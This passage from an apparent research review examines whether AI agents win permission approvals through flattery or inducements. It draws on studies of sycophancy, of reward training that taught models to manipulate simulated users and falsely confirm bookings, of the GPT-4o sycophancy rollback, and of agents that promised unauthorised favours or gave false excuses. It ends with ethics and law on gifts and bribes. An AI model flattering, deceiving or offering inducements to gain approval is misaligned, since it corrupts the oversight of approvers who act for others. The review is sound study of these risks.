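| None | 78.4% | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive | 94.3% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Always agree | 94.3% | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The two sycophantic versions validated users equally often, but the one with stronger instructions was far more likely to tell both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault and to abandon a correct answer. Counting only friendly remarks would not have revealed this difference. All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, where no user was pushing for a particular answer.

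Even without special instructions, the model was sycophantic. On three sets of two-choice questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, when 50% would be neutral. But it is a small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave quite differently.

Agents have more opportunities to give in to users than chatbots that answer once, because people comment on agents' work and ask for changes. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested a simple version of this with six older models. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. When a user then asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user instead claimed the opposite of whatever the model had answered, the models changed 15.5% to 34% of their answers, and average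 accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

Some of Jittham's figures are inconsistent. When the user contradicted the models, 19.4% of answers reportedly changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. That should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, unless the models' first answers were much better in that version of the test. The paper's headline result is a rise of 12.8 points in how often the models called reviews genuine, but its results for the individual models average 11.2. That rise is also a poor measure of sycophancy, because the user disagreed with "genuine" as readily as with "fake".

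The experiment supports the conclusion that models often give up correct answers when someone objects. This is more limited than the paper's title suggests, because the models used no tools and asked for no permissions. The finding could matter for approvals if an agent correctly warns that a backup is incomplete and an engineer insists that it is fine. If the agent gave way, the engineer would be more confident even though the backup was still incomplete.

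### From a good feeling to a permission

Most of these experiments measured what people felt about an AI or said they intended to do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that research on automation distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. Giving an agent access to a database is a form of reliance. None of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, or Naveed and Fain measured whether people gave an AI access or approved an agent's action.

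The pleasure of a compliment adds to the immediate benefit of saying yes, though it is probably worth no more than a few seconds of work. Flattery could matter more by increasing trust, which makes the risk seem smaller. Suppose it led the person without present bias in the earlier worked example to estimate the risk at 1.2% instead of 2%. The expected loss would then seem to be 2.88 minutes, and they would approve to save 3 minutes. Nobody has shown that a compliment shifts an estimate by that much, and Cheng and colleagues found that trust rose by only 6–9% on a general rating scale.

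Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to measuring an approval. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that planned to build an automated flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

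Some participants had an assistant with a neutral tone, while others had one that opened its answers with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The researchers also varied whether the assistant related its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In each of the four versions, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. Neither the praise nor the personal references made a detectable difference.

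The assistant made the same arguments in every version, and they seem to have influenced people far more than its manners did. But its praise was formulaic, concerned the participant's question rather than their judgment or skill, and didn't depend on what they decided. With only about 100 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points. Participants also made a hypothetical decision about public money, with nothing of their own at risk and no agent asking for access.

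People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. This fits the idea that trust leads to reliance, but the researchers measured trust after the decision, so people may have rated the assistant highly because they had just followed its advice. Even if trust leads to approval, the warm version's praise didn't make people trust it more than the neutral version.

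Flattery may influence which agent people use more than it influences any single approval. In the last experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people chose to keep using the version that agreed with them. If people choose their work agents for similar reasons, agreeable agents will make more of the requests. An agreeable agent could then collect more permissions than its competitors even if its compliments never changed an approval decision.

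A direct test would give engineers the same mix of safe and unsafe requests, with praise added at random. It would also need a group who received the praise some days before the requests, since Chan and Sengupta's coupon experiment suggests that the delay might matter.

### When warmth backfires and when it helps

Praise can also make an AI less persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, when the assistant was warm but didn't refer to people's background, their confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than with the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have revealed an intention to persuade, or that the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they didn't test either explanation. When the assistant was both warm and personal, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

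*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because people found so much agreement inauthentic or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues found weaker evidence of a similar effect. Support from the AI increased people's belief in its integrity, but the increase was smaller when the reply was also warm.

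People may also reward sycophancy only up to a point. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the two sycophantic versions no higher for respect, satisfaction or trust than the model without special instructions. That model was already quite sycophantic, so participants may have noticed little extra agreement.

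People rated the version that put accuracy first lower for respect than the version that always agreed (an average of 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47), although the accuracy-first version was instructed to remain respectful. They also trusted it less than the model without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

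If the wording was the problem, there is a good case for warmth, because people who find an agent disrespectful may stop reading even its accurate warnings. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the accurate version added almost 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 9 for those who used the model without special instructions. They were evidently willing to act on criticism, though the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably.

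Warmth can also support careful decisions. When an agent thanks an engineer for asking about backups, it praises a question that makes the approval safer. It could thank the engineer just as warmly for refusing, so that the pleasant reply doesn't depend on approval. Chan and Sengupta's results suggest that people who already feel good about themselves are harder to flatter, so an agent that treats its approver with respect might make later flattery less effective.

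It may be hard to build an agent that is warm without being sycophantic. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which training language models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who wants a friendlier agent would therefore need to check whether it still gives users bad news, such as telling an engineer that a backup is incomplete.

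## How training on immediate approval can teach inducement

Developers can unintentionally train an agent to flatter people. If training rewards whatever people immediately like, it rewards compliments and promises of less work as well as correct answers. In an experiment with simulated users, this kind of training reliably produced manipulation. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's model. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic after the company began rewarding it for users' thumbs-up ratings. There is much less evidence that agents offer inducements deliberately. The best evidence comes from a simulated office where agents offered favours to each other, not to people.

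### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training steps. The company gives a model a prompt, the model writes responses, and one or more reward signals score them. The company then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores may come from automated checks, users' ratings or a preference model, which learns from human judgments to predict what people would prefer. Developers use preference models because people can't rate every response.

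Suppose an engineer scores an agent's request as soon as they have read it. With the symbols from the approval rule, the score is roughly:

S = m + b − sβδĉ

Here m is how good the action looks on its merits, b is what the engineer gains at once by agreeing, and ĉ is the later loss the engineer expects. As before, β and δ reduce the weight of the future, and s is the share of the loss that the engineer cares about. Someone who looked back a year later and thought only of the company would use a different score:

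V = m* − c

In this version, m* is how good the action really was, and c is the actual loss. The formula leaves out the engineer's free evening because it didn't make the access any better. But the developer trains on S, and records it before anyone knows c. S stays the same even if the database disappears a month later.

An agent can therefore raise its score by proposing a better action (a higher m), adding a side benefit (a higher b) or making the risk look smaller than it is (a lower ĉ with the same c). The training update treats points gained in these three ways the same. An engineer who expects to regret an approval will give the request a lower score, so expected regret can affect training. Unexpected regret can affect it only if the developer waits for that regret to appear.

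A slight advantage in approval can have a large effect if training continues long enough. Suppose an agent has two ways of asking an engineer for database access, and only the second mentions that the engineer could finish early. Engineers approve the first version 60% of the time and the second 66%. If an approval scores 1 and a refusal 0, the average scores are 0.60 and 0.66. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the second version by e^(0.06η), where η (eta) is the size of the training step. With η at 1, an agent that starts out using the second version 5% of the time would use it about 51% of the time after 50 rounds and more than 95% after 100.

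If the second version had instead attached the log of a successful backup test and won the same 66%, it would have spread at the same rate.

The argument depends on what approvers reward. In the flood-barrier experiment, praise made no detectable difference to people's decisions, so training on those decisions would hardly have favoured it. The model must also sometimes make such remarks before training can reinforce them. Finally, developers combine several scores. OpenAI's include scores for correctness, safety and compliance with its written rules, and any of these could count against an inducement that users enjoy.

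### A demonstration with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop to see what it would produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Language models played the users, in 128,000 opening situations across four settings:

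| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
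| Political questions | Reveals an opinion through the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in the Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The training method reinforced whichever chance variations in the replies earned better ratings. It had no special way of searching for manipulative tactics, and nobody had told the models to use them.

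The therapy setting is the closest to inducement, because the user enjoys being agreed with. The false booking confirmations are plain deception, and they worked because users couldn't see what the tool had done. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the simulated users gave their ratings before any long-term harm could affect them. The researchers list such short-sighted ratings as one reason real feedback might reward harmful replies. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

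In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still treated the two groups differently when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them.

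Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves. An agent that asked the same engineer for permission every day would have even more information about that person, though no agent in the experiment asked for permission.

The researchers tried to prevent the problem by adding conversations from two public safety datasets to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The models scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so they looked safer than they were. These tests were also poor at detecting the problem, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were exploitable.

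They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that followed written principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

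The booking result suggests that filtering out lies could make inducements more common if they raise ratings. A filter that removes only lies would keep "you can finish early if you approve", because the statement is true.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified encouraging harm as being for the user's own good. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). The model had never written out its reasoning during training, so the ratings had not directly rewarded these excuses. An agent that had learned to offer inducements might likewise say it only wanted to spare a busy engineer some trouble, and that explanation would be poor evidence of whether it had a plan.

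The experiment shows that the loop can teach a model to manipulate the people who rate it, but not how often this happens with real users. The researchers decided which replies the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users with such habits would be enough to teach a model to manipulate. This is plausible, but the test in which only 2% of users had these habits covered a single therapy setting. A commercial model handles thousands of subjects, and its developer scores it on much more than ratings.

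### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

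OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account on 2 May adds that the update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

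A small change in the balance between signals can have this effect. Let w be the weight on users' immediate reactions (S), and let Q be the score from everything else:

R = wS + (1 − w)Q

Suppose a flattering reply gains 0.06 on S but loses 0.02 on Q. If S has a weight of 0.2 and Q has 0.8, the weighted gain is 0.012 and the weighted loss is 0.016, so training makes flattery rarer. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the gain is 0.018 and the loss is 0.014, so training makes flattery more common. The gain and loss are equal when S has a weight of 0.25. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give no weights, but they show how training can switch from discouraging flattery to encouraging it even though the developer still penalises it.

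Immediate approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". A model that pleases people immediately has an advantage in this kind of trial as well as in training, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem.

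The episode is the best real example of the loop going wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. These views are partly compatible, since a thumbs-down often points to a particular failure, such as a wrong answer, while a thumbs-up can mean the answer was good or merely pleasant.

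### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs, if the AI makes moral judgments in the person's place, or if the person hands over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one common pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged.

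Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When the AI distorted someone's picture of reality, it usually validated what they already believed and seldom invented facts.

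To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, but it was well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some people who had sent messages Claude drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

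This is what we would expect from the training loop. Ratings fell when people felt regret before rating, and stayed high when they didn't realise they had been misled. But part of the difference comes from the method, because the researchers often identified people who had acted against their values by their expressions of regret, and people expressing regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Anyone who regretted a message the next day and never returned to the conversation would not have appeared in this group.

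A developer does not necessarily reward behaviour that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then chose the best reply from increasingly large random samples of these answers. The share of disempowering replies among its choices neither rose nor fell much as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured such replies.

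The preference model therefore didn't have the bias found in users' ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The AI system that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction, and the prompts were artificial. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every developer's training rewards whatever users enjoy. It fits OpenAI's view that its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the balance of reward signals changed.

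Sharma and colleagues caution that users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less disempowering reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed. The classifiers also made mistakes, although more than 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

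The researchers also suggest that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may want to hand over the job and be just as glad a month later. If so, the thumbs-up reflects the merits of the reply, and training on it would give people what they want. The researchers stress that deference isn't necessarily harmful. Asking the same users again after some weeks would help to show whether their wish to defer lasts, but the study examined each conversation in isolation.

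The study provides little evidence about permission requests. Its first filter removed purely technical uses of tools, which would include much of what coding agents do. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. An engineer who approves a risky command to save time may not have acquired a false belief or handed over a moral judgment, so these classifiers might well have rated the conversation harmless.

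### Whether agents offer favours deliberately

No research paper seems to have documented an agent offering a person a reward or favour in return for permission. Developers' system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and incident reports may contain such cases. The closest research evidence comes from agents that made offers to other agents.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a small company in which four employees let their personal AI agents divide up two tasks. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had each privately refused to work with Bob, a colleague who had harassed them. Bob had to do the first task, and either Alice or Carol had to join him. Alice's and Carol's agents learned of the problem from private messages and usually competed for the second task. Each agent needed the other to give way, which is a little like needing approval.

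Nobody told the agents to make offers, but 31 of the 180 that represented Alice or Carol promised the other employee a favour, such as reviewing her work. The employee who would have had to keep the promise never authorised it. One agent promised access to meetings that the employee it represented didn't attend.

Claude Opus 5 made offers in 11 of its 20 turns as Alice's or Carol's agent, Qwen3.8-flash in 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Few offers explicitly depended on the other employee taking the task with Bob. Claude Opus 5 mostly promised help regardless of who took the task.

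To find out why agents made offers, the researchers read the reasoning that Qwen3.8-flash wrote before each one. They combined runs from two versions of the experiment, which gave them 81 offers from 120 agents:

| Type of offer | Number | What the reasoning contained |
|---|---|---|
| Consolation | 24 | A plan to refuse the task but help whoever had to take it |
| Strategic | 23 | A search for something that would get the other side to give way |
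| Rhetorical | 20 | No thought about the offer, which was a figure of speech |
| Gratitude | 9 | Thanks to a colleague who had already given way |
| Other | 5 | None of the above |

In one of the strategic cases, the agent wrote "What can I offer?" in its reasoning and listed "options to sweeten" the deal. These 23 offers are the best evidence that a current agent can think of an inducement by itself and choose it for its effect. But they come from one model in one scenario, and another AI model sorted them into types. A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent why it acted, as the excuses in the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggest.

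The other 58 offers look more like ordinary workplace courtesy. Language models learn from human writing, in which colleagues often say "I owe you one". A model could pick up the phrase there without ever getting a higher score for using it, so the experiment can't show that training on approval produced any of these offers.

The offers almost never worked. The other agent mentioned a favour among its reasons for giving way in only one run. But the favours were small, and the other agent was trying to protect its employee from someone who had harassed her. An engineer with mild doubts about a request might be easier to win over.

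Agents gave misleading reasons far more often than they offered favours. Of the 135 agents that ran on openly available models and tried to avoid Bob, 107 made a false claim or presented a true fact as their real reason when it wasn't. An agent that wants something from an approver may therefore be more likely to give a misleading reason than to offer something in return.

Taraz and colleagues also tested for a motive without relying on an agent's explanation. In a variation of the experiment, a colleague, George, asked Alice for an hour at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposed the same hour for his first meeting with her. Alice's agent explicitly cited the clash as a reason to avoid Bob's task in 28 of 70 runs. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agent asked George to move or turned down his 4 p.m. slot in 58 of 62 runs. Alice ended up working with Bob every time, so the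 appointment was evidently an excuse. A similar comparison could show whether an agent mentions an early finish more often when it has more to gain from the approval.

Tests in which AI agents try to influence an AI reviewer have mostly covered methods other than inducement. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. Every model tested turned some rejections into approvals, but the paper did not test offers separately.

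*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested how AI agents respond when someone else makes the offer. The agents acted as auditors while a superior or the client's finance chief pressed them to change an estimate. They yielded in 194 of 1,484 trials when the request came with a neutral sentence, but in only 52 of 1,484 when it came with a hint of promotion or a job, so the offer seems to have acted as a warning.

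A career is an odd thing to offer an AI system, so the agents may have recognised the offer as a textbook threat to an auditor's independence. But if AI reviewers generally react this way, training an agent on their approvals would discourage open offers, though it might not discourage a passing remark about how much time the access would save.

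## When an offer is improper: ethics, developers' rules and law

Offering an engineer an early finish in return for database access is improper mainly because the engineer is deciding for other people. Rules on gifts and bribes address this problem directly, and they apply even to people whose judgment is sound. AI developers' rules for their models nearly cover such offers, but the wording is open to dispute. Consumer and data protection law mostly does not cover them, because it protects people who give away something of their own.

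### The case for true offers

People often sell their consent. Supermarkets give discounts to customers who let them record purchases, and California's privacy law expressly allows businesses to pay people for personal data, as long as the terms are not "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious". If an agent's offer is truthful and small, it's hard to see why it would be worse than these.

The early finish also counts as an offer, not a threat, on the standard account, which the philosopher Robert Nozick gave in *Coercion* (1969). Suppose the engineer would ordinarily refuse the access and work until six. After the agent's offer, the engineer can still do that, or can approve and leave at five. Refusing leaves the engineer no worse off than before, so an engineer who approves must prefer the new option.

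The offer's honesty also counts in its favour. Lasting access does end the permission prompts, and most engineers would want to know that. And skipping a check to save time is often the right decision, as Herley's calculations about security advice showed.

This argument assumes that the person chooses well and bears the consequences. Even then, a new option can have a drawback. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that once people get a new option, they can no longer have the old outcome without having chosen it. An engineer who works late because the job takes that long doesn't have to explain why. After the offer, working late is a choice, and an impatient manager may ask about it. The effect is probably slight for one request, but it would grow if the whole team knew that everyone else had clicked "Always".

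### Manipulation

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives an account of manipulation on which even true statements can be manipulative. People have ideals for their own thinking, such as believing what the evidence supports and giving each consideration the weight it deserves. On this account, someone manipulates you by trying to move you away from those ideals as the manipulator sees them. A friend who sincerely thinks you undervalue your free time doesn't manipulate you by mentioning it. A car dealer manipulates you by using a free umbrella to distract you from the price, knowing that the umbrella is no reason to buy a car.

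The same sentence about finishing early could therefore be manipulation from one agent and honest advice from another. An agent that has only learned that such sentences win approvals may have no view about how much an evening should count, and it's unclear what Noggle's account implies about that agent.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The engineer can read the offer, but can't see that training favoured this sentence because it had worked on other people, or that the agent chose it after the engineer complained of being tired. Whether that makes the offer a hidden influence is debatable.

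The objection is strongest when the person is present-biased. The person with a β of 0.6 in the earlier worked example would refuse the request if asked a day ahead, but approves it on the day. If the immediate benefit changes only the answer given on the day, the approval depends on a weakness that the person would probably disown.

The objection does not apply, however, when an engineer calmly decides that a free evening matters more than other people's data. This engineer has made no mistake about the facts and may have no present bias. The decision is bad for the customers even though no one bypassed the engineer's judgment.

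### Undue inducement

The Belmont Report (1979), which set out ethical principles for American research on human subjects, describes undue influence as offering "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" to obtain compliance. The usual worry is that a large payment will lead a poor volunteer to overlook the dangers of a drug trial.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004) that this worry is mostly misplaced. In his view, an inducement is undue only if it is so attractive that people judge badly and take a serious risk of harm. Ethics committees should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks, and if they have, a large payment can at worst tempt people into a study that is reasonable to join.

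Emanuel's defence doesn't apply to the database request, because the engineer's approval is itself the check. If the offer weakens the engineer's scrutiny, there may be no committee that also reviews the request. A company could add a similar safeguard by having its security staff limit what any engineer can grant. A small offer within those limits would be much less worrying.

The evidence on large payments is fairly reassuring. In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, Halpern and colleagues (2021) randomly varied payments of up to $500 for joining real medical studies. Higher payments raised enrolment in one of two trials and did not make people less attentive to risk in either. In *Informative Inducement* (2010), Cryder and colleagues found that people took higher payments as a sign of danger and spent longer reading about the risks. Similarly, the AI auditors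 in the previous section yielded less often when the request came with a hint of promotion.

These results suggest that the size of a benefit is a poor guide to how worrying an agent's offer is. The early finish is too small to count as undue by the usual standard, but a benefit that small also gives approvers no reason to question why a coding tool is offering to save them some clicks.

### Corruption of someone who decides for others

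The engineer holds the power to grant access on behalf of the company and is supposed to use it for the company's purposes. The remaining objection is that a private benefit gives the engineer a reason to use it for something else. This objection applies however small the benefit is, and even if the engineer's judgment is sound.

Under the approval rule, such benefits can be small and still win approval. Suppose the access carries an expected loss of $1,000 and the engineer gives that loss only 2% of its full weight. Ignoring present bias and discounting, the engineer would approve the access for any benefit worth more than $20 to them. The company itself would want more than $1,000.

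Common accounts of good oversight can miss this. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, describes effective oversight as requiring the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems. An engineer could have all of these and still approve the access in order to get home early.

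A person who decides for others can't make a private benefit proper by consenting to it, but the company often can. If the company bought the agent partly so that its engineers could leave on time, and it knows what they give up in return, the early finish is closer to a perk than a bribe. But the customers haven't agreed to anything, so the company's consent doesn't settle whether the access is fair to them.

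The objections give different answers when the details of the case change:

| Version of the request | Manipulation | Undue inducement | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tired engineer gives in to an early finish | Probably | No, the benefit is too small | Yes |
| A rested engineer coolly makes the same trade | No | No | Yes |
| A hobbyist gets the same offer about their own files | Only if it exploits a weakness | No | No |
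| The company knows about the early finish and accepts it | Still possible | No | Mostly not |
| The agent praises the engineer's expertise | Probably, if it replaces checking | No | Doubtful, since praise is hardly a payment |
| A hobbyist gets $5,000 to run dangerous code at home | Possibly | Probably | No |

The rested engineer is the best reason to keep corruption separate from manipulation. A company that protected its staff only from manipulation would have no grounds to object if an engineer knowingly traded customers' safety for a personal benefit. But a ban on every private benefit would stop people like the hobbyist from making reasonable decisions about their own things. A sensible rule would therefore be stricter when the approver acts for others, and would treat flattery as manipulation.

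### Rules on gifts

Ethics rules for the executive branch of the US government generally allow an employee to accept an unsolicited gift worth $20 or less, up to a total of $50 a year from any one source. Cash doesn't qualify, and an employee can't bring a $30 gift within the limit by paying the extra $10.

These limits apply to gifts from people with business before the employee's agency and to gifts given because of the employee's position. Nobody has to show that a gift changed a decision, so the limits avoid the hardest part of the working test, which is finding out what the approver would have done without the benefit.

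The $20 exception does not allow an employee to accept any gift, even a $5 lunch, in return for being influenced in an official act. The rules also forbid accepting gifts so often that a reasonable person would think the employee was using public office for private gain.

Frequency would matter a great deal with agents. If an engineer's time is worth $60 an hour, 20 minutes of free time is worth $20. Sparing the engineer 5 minutes of prompts each day would be worth $5 a day and would use up the $50 allowance in ten working days. The saved time would count as a gift only if the engineer keeps it. If it goes into other work for the company, the company receives the benefit.

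Some agents can also give away things that cost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a PlayStation 5. Neither agent was trying to get permission for anything, but an agent with similar freedom could easily exceed a $20 limit by accident.

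Gift rules are poorly suited to limiting praise. The federal definition of a gift covers favours, discounts, hospitality and other items "having monetary value", and a compliment has none. A dollar limit such as $50 a year makes no sense for compliments, so a company that wanted to limit flattery would need a different kind of rule.

### Bribes and gratuities

American federal law distinguishes a bribe from an illegal gratuity. A bribe requires corrupt intent to influence an official act, or to be influenced in one, and carries up to 15 years in prison. A gratuity is something of value given "for or because of" an official act, and carries up to two years. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999), the Supreme Court explained that a bribe requires an exchange, while a gratuity may be a reward for an act the official has already done or decided to do. The Court also held that prosecutors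 must link a gratuity to a particular official act, so a gift that only builds goodwill is not a crime under the gratuity provision.

An AI agent could offer an exchange, a reward or a gift that builds goodwill. "Approve this and I'll write your overdue incident report" is an exchange. Writing the report as thanks for yesterday's approval is a reward, and writing it a week before requesting anything builds goodwill. The password experiment with chocolate suggests that a gift before the request can influence people without any exchange, so a company that banned only exchanges would still allow some of the more effective offers.

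Rewards after the fact are harder to judge. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that another federal law, which covers state and local officials, applies to bribes but not to gratuities. An Indiana mayor had received $13,000 from a truck company after his city bought its trucks. The majority worried that a broader reading would make ordinary thank-you gifts crimes, and left such gifts to state and local rules.

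Rewards are a greater worry with an agent than in a single sale of trucks, because the agent will make another request within the hour. An engineer who gets a favour after every approval and none after a refusal will soon expect a favour for approving, so after a few weeks a reward for the last approval is hard to distinguish from an offer for the next one.

### Cheap meals and prescribing

Doctors also decide for others, and drug companies buy many of them lunch. DeJong and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared public records of company payments with prescriptions for four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, and their average value was below $20. The researchers looked at how often doctors chose the promoted drug over others of the same kind:

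| Promoted drug | Used for | Odds of prescribing it after one meal, compared with no meal |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 1.18 times as high |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.52 times as high |
| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 1.70 times as high |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 2.18 times as high |

Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at higher rates still.

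These figures can't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives may prefer to invite doctors who already like the drug, and those doctors may be more willing to come. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) deals with much of this problem by following the same doctors over time. Doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months just after a payment from its maker. Before the payment, their prescribing of it had not been rising faster than other doctors'. The drugs they prescribed afterwards were of slightly lower quality on average, but the difference was too small to matter much to patients.

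Neither study separates the effect of the food from the effect of the conversation. A representative who brings sandwiches also talks about the drug for half an hour, and the doctor may learn something true. An agent likewise makes its offer while explaining its request.

The meals are still the best evidence that benefits of about $20 can accompany changes in what trained professionals decide for other people. They are probably weaker evidence about a single permission request, because a lunch is part of a relationship that may last for years. A doctor who prescribes one adequate drug in place of another also takes a small risk, less than that of giving an agent permanent access to customers' data.

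### What developers ask of their models

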